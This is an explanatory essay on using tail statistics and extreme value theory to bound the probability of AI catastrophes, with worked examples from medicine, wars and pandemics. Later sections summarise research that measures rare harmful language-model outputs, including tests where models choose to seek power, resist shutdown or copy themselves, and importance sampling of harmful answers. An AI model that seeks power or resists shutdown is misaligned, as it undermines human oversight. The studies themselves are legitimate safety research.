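# Can statistical tail estimation bound the probability of worst-case AI outcomes?

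## What it means to bound the probability of a worst case

Statistical tail estimation is a family of methods for estimating the probability of events too rare to estimate by counting past cases, such as a flood larger than any on record. Dam builders, insurers and aviation regulators use these or similar methods. Researchers now ask whether the methods can also set a defensible upper limit on the probability of extreme harm from artificial intelligence (AI), from a single dangerous chatbot answer to human extinction.

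Published estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differ widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that a panel of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The panel defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, which includes extinction, so extinction by a given date can't be more likely than a catastrophe by that date. The panel's estimate for 2050, long after Hubinger's decade ends, is still only 2%. The two estimates therefore conflict even though they cover different events and dates, and it would be useful to know whether any evidence could rule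 out one of them.

Inconsistent definitions make such comparisons harder. Insiders often exchange estimates of "p(doom)", which Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes as shorthand for a best guess at the probability of an AI doomsday. Some of them mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of expert judgments, it can mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. A single very expensive cyberattack could therefore count as a catastrophe for MIT's experts but fall far short of one for the institute's panel.

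It helps to fix four outcomes, each much worse than the one before:

- one harmful output: a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, gives an answer it should never give, such as working instructions for a weapon
- an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, a threshold from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*
- an AI catastrophe, in which AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity (the institute counts deaths over a five-year period)
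- human extinction

Forecast probabilities drop steeply as the outcomes become more severe. The panel's median expert gave the 50-death event a 62% chance by 2050, compared with the 2% for a catastrophe. The available evidence decreases even faster, since a developer can inspect a billion outputs but nobody will ever have data on past human extinctions.

### Frequencies, beliefs, estimates and bounds

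A probability distribution over harm describes how likely each size of harm is, and its tail covers the rare, extreme values. People often confuse several different kinds of statement about the tail.

An observed frequency is the number of events divided by the number of trials. A degree of belief is how strongly someone expects an event, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not it is based on counts. Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief. So is the 10% to 20% given by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who told CNN that anyone who offers such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. A best estimate is the single figure a person would settle on given everything they know, and it carries no guarantee. An upper bound is a number that the true probability does not exceed, at a stated confidence and under stated assumptions.

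*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through a medical case in which the observed frequency, the upper bound and the best estimate of a risk are very different. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans, that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first 167 patients given a new agent have no reaction. The observed frequency is therefore zero, which nobody should take for the true risk. The 95% upper bound is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so anyone who read it as an estimate would reject the new agent even though no patient had reacted to it. The paper then adds what a doctor would have believed beforehand, which is that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one and, with 95% probability, less than five times as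 risky. Updating that belief on the 167 patients gives a best estimate of 0.022%, about one-eightieth of the upper bound.

Using a bound where a decision needs an estimate can lead to underestimating a risk. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening program that had until then given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the best estimate of the false-alarm rate gives a 5.3% chance that the child is ill, while the upper bound of 3 in 13,000 gives 1.8%. The seemingly conservative bound makes illness look less likely because it assumes that false alarms are more common. The same mistake could occur with a monitor that flags dangerous behavior by an AI system.

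The estimate is not always preferable because it depends on the prior belief. For the contrast agent, that prior came from an older agent with a known record, but there is no older AI with a known rate of catastrophes on which to base one.

### Three divided by n

The simplest upper bound needs no prior at all. Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability p of ending in the feared event, and that the trials do not affect one another. The chance that n trials all pass quietly is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the stranger a long quiet record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would turn up only one time in twenty:

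(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Confidence of 95% means that if the true probability were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that p is below the bound, which would again require a prior.

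Doctors call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons who claimed zero deaths in their series of operations, but only for samples above 30. The rule also applies to test driving. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Kalra and Paddock, who did that calculation, concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety.

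The rule does well for single outputs of a language model. A billion harmless outputs give an upper bound of 3 in a billion on the probability that an output is harmful. But a service that produces a billion outputs a day could still produce three harmful ones daily without contradicting that bound. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer with no prior belief about a critical program, who has watched it run without failure for some period, should give only even odds that it will run as long again. Similarly, after a billion harmless outputs, such an observer should give only even odds that the next billion will all be harmless.

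The rule gives only a weak bound for AI catastrophes because the record is so short. People have used AI widely for about four years, and no AI catastrophe has happened. With n = 4, the shortcut 3/n is too crude, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/4), gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 53% a year from this record alone.

Dividing the same four years into more trials, by counting days or conversations, doesn't lower the annual bound. There may have been a trillion conversations in that time, and a trillion without a catastrophe would put the bound at 3 in a trillion per conversation. But a year would then contain a quarter of a trillion conversations, and compounding that probability over all of them gives the same 53%.

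Hubinger's 10% over a decade is roughly 1% a year if spread evenly, and ruling out that rate by observation alone would take about 280 years without a worst-case outcome. Four such years are almost equally consistent with Hubinger's figure and the panel's. Establishing a bound of 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 such years, and AI would have to stay unchanged throughout.

Four years without a catastrophe do not support a reliable estimate of the risk either. After n successes in n trials, and starting from ignorance, the expected probability of success on the next trial is (n + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to software development methods with a perfect record. For those four years it gives 5/6, or a 17% chance of catastrophe in the coming year. Hardly anyone on either side of the argument believes that figure. It comes mostly from how the formula represents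 ignorance, and other representations are equally defensible. Winkler and colleagues show that after ten trials with no events, priors meant to express ignorance put the 95th percentile for the event's probability anywhere from near zero to 24%.

### What has to be true for the bound to hold

The arithmetic is easy, and nearly all the possible errors are in the assumptions. The calculation assumes that the events counted are of the kind feared, that the process stays the same, that the trials are independent, and that nobody changes the process in response to the record.

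A billion harmless chat replies bound the rate of harmful chat replies, but they are no evidence of what a system will do once it controls a laboratory or a power grid. Even when the sample covers the right kind of event, the bound holds only if someone notices each occurrence. An output that helps somebody do damage six months later will appear harmless in the log. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any claim of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

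The requirement that the process stay unchanged is strict. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, requires future inputs to follow exactly the same distribution as the recorded inputs, and gives an example of how a tiny difference ruins the bound. In the example, a particular combination of input values switches critical software into a hidden maintenance mode, where it stops doing its job. The operating history doesn't contain this combination because the maintainers know to avoid it. A new customer's data occasionally contain it, so the software keeps failing, even though past and future inputs differ in only this one respect.

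Changing the program also weakens the evidence from earlier testing. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that the only apparent way to regain confidence is another long run without failure. AI developers replace their models every few months, so n keeps falling back towards zero for the system in use. This is a clear case of what statisticians call a non-stationary process, one whose probabilities change over time.

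Failures of independence are harder to notice. Outputs are not independent when copies of one model share the same flaws and users ask similar things. If a billion outputs were answers to a thousand distinct questions, each asked a million times, they would carry little more information about unfamiliar questions than a thousand trials would. The bound for those questions would then be about 3 in 1,000 rather than 3 in a billion.

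The last condition fails because people respond to what they learn about the system. An attacker who discovers a rare input that breaks it will send that input deliberately and as often as possible, a danger Ladkin raises for the maintenance mode. Developers patch faults, and they may give the system riskier work because its record is clean. The probability is therefore endogenous, meaning that it depends on what people do, including how they respond to an estimate of it.

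None of these doubts shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose a tester wants to show that fewer than one output in a thousand is harmful, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the checking tool misses a whole class of harmful outputs. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a working tool would have about a 1% chance of finding no harmful outputs in 4,600 trials. Further clean trials would reduce that chance but not the doubt about the tool, which would then be the larger of the two. Littlewood and Strigini observed this shift in practice when they looked back at their paper in 2011. Cheap computing had made enormous tests feasible, and doubts about the test equipment had become a more important limit on what anyone could claim.

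The premises come close to holding in one case at the top of the ladder. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. Under a constant annual extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), the continuous version of the formula above. A natural extinction risk above 1 in 14,000 a year would have given us less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, and by a less strict standard the risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. This record might be biased because only survivors can observe it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled that effect and found that it loosened the bounds by less than a factor of two, unless observers take a long and nearly fixed time to emerge.

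That bound covers asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural hazards nobody has thought of. It works because humans have always faced these hazards, and their rates have not risen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not extend the bound to risks our ancestors never faced, and AI is one of them.

### Other routes to a number

Counting gives 53% a year, and a tighter figure requires something besides the count. One option is to model scenarios by splitting the disaster into steps, giving each step a probability and combining the probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini warn that such models often come straight from the system's design and so leave out errors its designers never imagined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues similarly avoided adding up a list of natural hazards because nobody could be confident that the list was complete.

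Another approach is to ask people to estimate the probability, preferably through a structured procedure. This turns degrees of belief into usable numbers, but they depend on how well anyone can judge probabilities far smaller than those of daily life.

Extrapolation stays closest to the data. It measures how quickly milder events that have already happened become rarer as they get worse, then extends that pattern past the worst event on record. The result depends on whether the pattern continues there, where there are no observations to check it against.

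## How extreme value theory extrapolates beyond the data

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that handles this kind of extrapolation. Engineers use it to work out how high a dyke must be, given a century of river levels. They fit a curve to only the highest levels, because a curve fitted to all the levels would mostly describe ordinary days and be a poor guide to extremes.

The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes two ways to select extreme values. Analysts can keep the largest value in each period, such as a year, or every value above a high threshold. In both cases, a theorem determines which curve to fit.

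### Two theorems about extremes

For yearly maxima, the basis is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Draw n values independently from one distribution, write down the largest, and repeat. The recorded maxima have a distribution of their own, which shifts and stretches as n grows. Suppose that, after correcting for the shift and the stretch, this distribution settles into some fixed shape. Then the shape must belong to a single family, the generalized extreme value distribution:

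P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The parameter μ sets the location, σ sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ controls how slowly the tail thins out. The theorem is so useful because applying it doesn't require knowing the distribution of the original values. The main condition is that the maxima, once rescaled, converge to a limiting distribution, which is true for most textbook distributions but not all.

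Keeping only the maximum wastes data. In a year with three great floods it discards two of them, even if both were higher than anything in the following decade. The threshold method keeps all three, and its basis is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. Take any distribution that meets the condition above, and look only at the amounts by which its values exceed a threshold. As the threshold rises towards the top of the range, the distribution of these excesses gets ever closer to a generalized Pareto distribution:

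P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). ξ is the same as in the formula for maxima, but σ now measures the typical size of an excess and depends on the threshold. Belzile and Davison call the conditions mild in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (2026). Analysts can allow for some dependence between values, such as when floods come in clusters, but the basic method needs a process whose probabilities stay the same over time.

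A short calculation shows why this curve permits extrapolation. Suppose the excesses over some threshold follow the formula, and raise the threshold by a distance d. Among the values that pass the new threshold, the share that pass it by more than y is

[1 + ξ(d + y)/σ]^(−1/ξ) ÷ [1 + ξd/σ]^(−1/ξ) = [1 + ξy/(σ + ξd)]^(−1/ξ)

This is the same formula with ξ unchanged and σ + ξd in place of σ. So if the curve holds exactly above one threshold, it holds above every higher one, including thresholds beyond the worst event on record.

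### What the shape parameter does

If ξ is below zero, the tail has an upper limit σ/|ξ| above the threshold, and larger events are impossible. The 2021 heatwave in western North America exceeded a fitted limit of this kind. If ξ is zero, each increase of σ in the size of the event divides the probability by about 2.7. If ξ is above zero, the tail eventually follows a power law, in which multiplying the size of the event by ten divides the probability by a fixed factor. That factor is 100 for ξ = 0.5 and 10 for ξ = 1.

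The table gives the probability that a value already above the threshold exceeds it by more than one, ten or a hundred times σ.

| ξ | more than σ | more than 10σ | more than 100σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 37% | 5 in 100,000 | 4 × 10^(−44) |
| 0.1 | 39% | 1 in 1,000 | 4 in 100 billion |
| 0.5 | 44% | 3 in 100 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 9 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Close to the threshold, where most of the data lie, the five curves are hard to tell apart. At 100σ, moving from ξ = 0.1 to ξ = 1 raises the probability by a factor of more than 100 million. An analyst converts this to a probability per year by multiplying it by the number of times a year that values pass the threshold. With two exceedances a year and ξ = 0.5, an event of 100σ would occur about once every 1,300 years.

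When ξ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite. Events can be divided into tenfold bands of size, such as 10σ to 100σ and 100σ to 1,000σ. At ξ = 1, events in each band are ten times larger than those in the band below and about a tenth as likely, so every band adds roughly the same amount to the mean. There is no last band, so the sum grows without limit. The average of the recorded events never settles, because eventually a new event is larger than the sum of all earlier ones.

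Analysts have to estimate ξ from few data. Belzile and Davison's large-sample variance for the standard estimate implies a standard error of (1 + ξ)/√n for n exceedances. With 100 exceedances and an estimate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.15, so the 95% range for ξ runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. Holding σ fixed, the probability of an excess above 100σ then ranges from 2 in 10 million to 4 in 1,000. The upper end is about ten times the best estimate of 4 in 10,000. It could serve as an upper bound if the excesses follow the generalized Pareto curve at all sizes. Halving the standard error would take 400 exceedances.

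### Choosing the threshold

The analyst also has to choose the threshold above which values count as part of the tail. Setting it too low biases the estimate by including ordinary values, to which the theorem doesn't apply, while setting it too high leaves too few values for a precise estimate. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) adds that relying on a single threshold misstates the uncertainty of the final estimate, because the analyst could reasonably have chosen another.

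Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold and tried most of them on daily summer rainfall in Padua, Italy, from 1878 to 2016. One procedure set the threshold at 13.8 mm, which left 645 wet days and gave ξ = 0.07. Another set it at 37.9 mm, which left 100 days and gave ξ = 0.24. The higher estimate has a standard error of about 0.12 because it rests on so few days, so the two estimates do not contradict each other.

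The disagreement hardly matters to the city's engineers. The two procedures give 108 mm and 125 mm as the rainfall that Padua should expect to exceed in one summer out of a hundred. But the record covers 139 summers, so estimating a hundred-year storm requires almost no extrapolation. At 100σ, the same two values of ξ would give probabilities of about 1 in 8 trillion and 1.5 in a million. In simulations, Belzile and Davison found that no procedure was best for every kind of data and that the standard estimate gets worse once ξ reaches 0.5, although they add that tails this heavy are rare in applications.

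### Deaths in wars and pandemics

Deaths in wars and pandemics appear to have much heavier tails than that. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, assembled 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They set the threshold at 25,000 deaths, which left 331 conflicts, and estimated ξ at 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12. After scaling each death toll to today's world population, they got 1.59.

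A value above 1 implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb's solution is to stretch the scale before fitting the curve. If L is the smallest toll considered and H is the world population, they replace each toll Y with

Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

With H at 7.2 billion, a toll of 73 million deaths, about that of the Second World War, becomes 73.4 million. A toll of half of humanity goes from 3.6 billion to 5 billion, and a toll of everybody becomes infinite. The stretched tolls have no ceiling, so the generalized Pareto curve can apply to them. Cirillo and Taleb fit the curve to the stretched tolls and then convert back to real deaths, which makes the average finite. For conflicts above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, this "shadow mean" is 37 million deaths, about twice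 the plain average of the recorded tolls. It is higher because it includes wars that have not happened but to which the curve gives some probability.

With the same parameters, about 0.75% of the conflicts above the threshold would kill at least a tenth of humanity, and about 0.07% would kill 99%. But the second percentage depends on the formula used to transform the death tolls. An alternative formula, HY/(H − Y), also leaves small tolls almost unchanged and sends H to infinity. With the same ξ and σ, it barely alters the probability of losing a tenth of humanity but makes a 99% loss about seven times less likely. The deadliest conflict in the data killed 19% of the people then alive, so we cannot tell from the records which formula is right.

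Cirillo and Taleb checked whether errors in the historical record could explain their result. They randomly removed up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold, repeated this 100,000 times, and found that ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of cases. They also found no trend in the frequency of large wars since 1500. Conflicts with more than 5 million deaths have come about 93 years apart on average, so sixty years without one is weak evidence that such wars have become rarer. With gaps that long, a real change in either direction could also go undetected. Cirillo and Taleb write that humanity now has the technology to annihilate itself, which the Romans did not. If so, ancient wars are uncertain evidence about the upper end of the curve.

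The evidence on pandemics is thinner. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC, of which only 25 passed the threshold of 200,000 deaths. They estimated ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. When they varied every death toll at random by up to 20%, ξ stayed above 1 each time. This makes misreported tolls less of a concern, but most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of large epidemics, which this test doesn't address.

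Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, replied that the data do not establish an infinite mean. He fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve and the mean is finite. It fitted the 72 epidemics well, and artificial data drawn from it reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. A power law did about as well for the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths, but the log-normal was significantly better once he included smaller ones. The estimated tail also kept getting thinner as he raised the threshold, which is expected for a log-normal, whereas a true power law would have given a stable estimate.

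The dispute has little effect on the estimated probability of a disaster on the scale of an AI catastrophe, though it matters a great deal for the theory. Cirillo and Taleb's parameters give an epidemic with more than 1,000 deaths about a 5 in 1,000 chance of going on to kill 770 million people, a tenth of the world population in 2020. Corral's log-normal gives about 3 in 1,000. The standard error of ξ matters far more. With the scale fixed, the probability is 1 in 100,000 if ξ is two standard errors below its estimate and 2 in 100 if it is two above.

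The unit of measurement matters more than the choice between these two curves. When deaths are measured as a share of the people alive at the time, two of the 72 epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's table killed more than a tenth of humanity. By the table's figures, the Plague of Justinian killed about 29% and the Black Death about 35%.

### One record of war, many extinction risks

The curves agree less about the probability of extinction. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo fitted 111 types of distribution to the number of combatants killed each year from 1816 to 2014, as a share of world population, using only the deadliest tenth of the years. By his measure of fit, 102 of the distributions each accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation in the data, but the annual probabilities of extinction through war they implied ranged from zero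 to 15.7%.

An ordinary power law gave 0.0122% a year, close to an earlier estimate by the researcher Stephen Clare. The generalized Pareto curve gave exactly zero, because its estimated ξ was negative and its ceiling lay below the death of everyone. (Grilo fitted the curves to the logarithms of the deaths, so this zero isn't what a standard threshold analysis would necessarily produce.)

Humanity's survival rules out the highest of these figures, 15.7% a year, because the chance of surviving the 199 years in the data would then be about 2 in a million billion. But we can't use survival to distinguish 0.0122% from zero, since 199 years without extinction would be very likely either way.

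Grilo estimated the annual risk of an extinction-level war at about 6 in 100 trillion, the median of the hundred best fits, assuming that combatants make up half of all war deaths. Another way of averaging would have given a very different answer. In the discussion below *Can a war cause human extinction?*, he points out that 33 of the fits put the risk below 1 in 10 trillion, but adding one more fit to those, at 0.0219%, raises their mean to 6 in a million. He considers that jump unreasonable and would give the outlier very little weight. Clare, who conceded that his own estimate had been too high, thought some kind of mean was more sensible when nobody knows which model is right. He also doubted that a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads should expect an extinction-level war only once in 15 trillion years.

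Clare's other objection is that wars don't all come from the same distribution. He argues that the Second World War was so large partly because globalization and new weapons had made larger wars possible, and about a third of the data predate 1900. Grilo answered that the share of humanity killed in conflicts shows no clear trend over 600 years, and that more destructive weapons may also deter their use. Grilo has the better argument on the power law, because a power law makes a war that has killed 800 million people exactly as likely to reach 8 billion deaths as a war that has killed 8 billion is to reach 80 billion, which is impossible because it far exceeds the world's population.

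Grilo later repeated the analysis in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, using data from 1400 to 2000 that include civilians. This time the generalized Pareto curve gave an annual extinction risk of 0.035% and the ordinary power law gave practically zero, the reverse of the earlier result. Because the results varied so much, he then fitted power laws to smaller and smaller parts of the tail. The estimated annual risk was about 0.012% when the fit included almost half of the years, but about 9 in a trillion, more than ten million times lower, when it included only the 32 deadliest. Grilo prefers the lower figure because those years are the closest to extinction, and he regards 32 data points as enough.

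There are two reasons to doubt that. First, the deadliest years in these data fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, around the Thirty Years' War, so many of the 32 points may describe one war. Second, the size of those points depends on a correction for deaths missing from old records. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, called his rough figures for how many are missing little better than a wild guess. Grilo's correction, which is based on those figures, multiplies the recorded deaths of the 1630s by about twelve. Without it, the deadliest years would be those of the two world wars.

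### Whether the data have reached the tail

Estimating the probability of an event larger than any on record requires assuming some curve, and the theorems give a reason to choose the generalized Pareto. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) argues that extreme value theory has "no serious competing models" for this purpose. For most of Grilo's 111 distributions, the only justification was that they fit a few years of data. Far enough out, the tails of most standard distributions approach the generalized Pareto form anyway. An analyst who starts from that form has only two numbers to estimate and can state how uncertain they are. Cirillo and Taleb note that the Netherlands applied the theory to maximum sea levels when designing its dykes.

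However, the theorems describe a limit, and they do not establish how high a threshold must be for that limit to be a good approximation. The bell curve, a well-known example, has no maximum, and the limiting value of ξ for its tail is zero. Belzile and Davison note that the tail approaches this limit so slowly that, for all practical purposes, ξ is negative. An analyst who trusted the fit would therefore put a maximum on a quantity that has none. A fit to log-normal data can err in the opposite direction, making the tail seem too heavy. The log-normal's limiting ξ is also zero, yet Corral's artificial data looked like a power law with an infinite mean.

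A good fit to the recorded values doesn't show that the curve holds beyond them. In principle an analyst could estimate how fast the data approach the limit and correct for it, but Belzile and Davison say that the quantities involved are extremely difficult to estimate and seem impossible to use in data analysis. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war and commented on a draft of Grilo's first post, wrote that nobody can tell how close the data are to "asymptopia". He called such calculations "fun, but they are not science". The 95% range for ξ measures only the uncertainty from having few data. It assumes that the curve is correct, so it leaves out model error, which is the possibility that the curve itself is wrong.

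Slow convergence matters more the further the analyst extrapolates. Belzile and Davison are fairly relaxed about it, because a generalized Pareto curve with a somewhat different ξ often fits well over the range that an application needs. That is reasonable when estimating the probability of a storm slightly larger than any on record. But in the worst year of Grilo's first dataset, combatant deaths came to only 0.15% of humanity. If combatants make up half of all war deaths, as he assumes, extinction would kill about 330 times as many people as war did that year. The data can't show whether the curve continues, bends down or turns up over such a distance. Researchers who apply the method to language models can stay much closer to their data, since they can generate as many outputs as their budget allows.

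## Estimating how often language models produce rare harmful outputs

A language model picks each word of its answer at random, using probabilities it computes, so the same question can produce ninety-nine refusals and then a harmful answer. Query risk is the probability that a given input makes a model produce a specified harmful output. Testers can measure it even for a question that has never produced that output. If a model refuses all 1,000 test questions, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on its failure rate. Those questions still have different query risks, and the highest of them indicate how close the model came to failing.

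Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used these near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures in much larger sets of questions. They did this because developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of questions, but it may answer billions a day after release.

### A straight line through the ten worst queries

Query risks differ by many orders of magnitude, so the first step is to put them on a more convenient scale. A query with risk p gets the score

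ψ = −log(−log p)

where the logarithms are natural. A risk of 1 in a million has a score of −2.6, a risk of 50% has a score of 0.4, and a risk of 99% has a score of 4.6. The score grows without limit as p approaches 1.

Jones and colleagues then assume that the highest scores follow the simplest kind of tail in extreme value theory, the one with a shape parameter ξ of zero. In such a tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls along a straight line:

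log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and ignore the rest. Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the score of the worst query among n. Putting 1/n on the left gives

log(1/n) = aQ + b, and therefore Q = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper has log n − b here, apparently a sign error.) The forecast for the worst query's risk is then p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

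Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a 1 in a million risk of producing a harmful answer, which an ordinary test would almost certainly miss. If the slope is −1.5, going from 1,000 queries to 100,000 raises the score by log(100)/1.5, or about 3.1, and the worst of the 100,000 would have a risk of about 0.53. With a slope of −3, the score would rise by half as much, and the risk would be about 0.05.

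The same line gives the share of queries with a risk above 50%. In this example, that share would be about one in 89,000 if the slope is −1.5, and about one in 8 million if it is −3.

The weak point is the assumption that ξ is zero. Jones and colleagues justify it partly by analogy with training, where a model's error falls in a regular way as computation grows, and they compare drawing more queries to searching for longer. Ten scores can hardly test the assumption, because by the formula in the previous section, ten exceedances leave a standard error of about 0.3 on ξ, and even smaller departures from zero change the forecast considerably. With the slope of −1.5, a ξ of −0.2 would lower the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.53 to 0.16, and a ξ of 0.2 would raise it to 0.91.

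### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries that asked for forbidden information. They then chose one sentence containing some of that information and computed the probability that the answer would be exactly that sentence. This takes only one run of the model per query, because the sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive words.

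They did this for two Claude models and the base versions Anthropic made them from. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual worst query.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average.

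For comparison, they also made forecasts from a log-normal fit, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows the average errors as factors, so 10 means the forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low. The last two rows come from separate tests on misaligned choices.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
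|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst query | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a set risk | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: risk of the worst prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above 50% | 11 | 12,500 |

The third row concerns risk that accumulates over many queries. If a million people each ask one question with a risk of 1 in a million, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer.

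The log-normal fit also erred more often in the more dangerous direction, underestimating the worst query's risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the straight-line fit. Even the straight-line forecast is a best estimate rather than an upper bound, because the true risk exceeds it in about a third of cases. Jones and colleagues give no margin of uncertainty for their forecasts and list that as future work. When they used the method to choose between two models for writing attack queries, it tended to overestimate, and the overestimate grew with the length of the extrapolation.

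The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of harmful help, since a model can give the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment therefore used 100 to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, each checked for a keyword that signals harmful content. Forecasts of the worst query's risk were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. When no test query had a risk above 50% but a later one did, the forecast had predicted this 75% of the time. These results are encouraging, but part of the improvement comes from the sampling itself, because a risk that shows up in 500 samples is usually at least 1 in 500, which leaves much less room for errors of several orders of magnitude.

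The tests on misaligned choices involved no attackers. A model wrote about 100,000 system prompts, which are the standing instructions a business uses to set up a model as, for example, a sales or medical assistant. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions with two options, one of which was misaligned because it had the model seek power, resist a shutdown, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. Query risk here is the probability that the model chooses the misaligned option.

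Forecasts for the worst prompt missed by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. A developer would most need a forecast when no test prompt had pushed the misaligned option above 50%, and in those cases the errors were closer, at 14 and 18 points respectively. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well. They caution that the questions were few and artificial, and that a model's choice between two given options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

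### Measuring query risk with fewer samples

Sampling full answers is the most direct way to measure query risk, but it takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) started with this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without adding jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's training. They sent each request 10,000 times to each of five small models with downloadable weights and had a separate model grade the answers.

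When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B below about 1,000 samples per request, but to more above that number.

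A judge's mistakes could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of the requests would have at least one answer flagged as harmful among their 10,000 samples. The result for Olmo suggests a lower error rate, because the same judge flagged nothing in 82% of the requests. This evidence applies to the other models only if the judge is equally reliable on their answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned system might produce harm that a judge misses.

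To avoid taking 10,000 samples per question, they turned to importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. Instead of waiting for the original model to give a harmful answer, they sample from an altered copy that gives such answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. If the copy produces k answers, the estimate is

query risk ≈ (1/k) × sum over the harmful answers of [probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy]

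Suppose half of the copy's answers are harmful and each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the original. About 250 of 500 samples from the copy would then be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives a query risk of 1 in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

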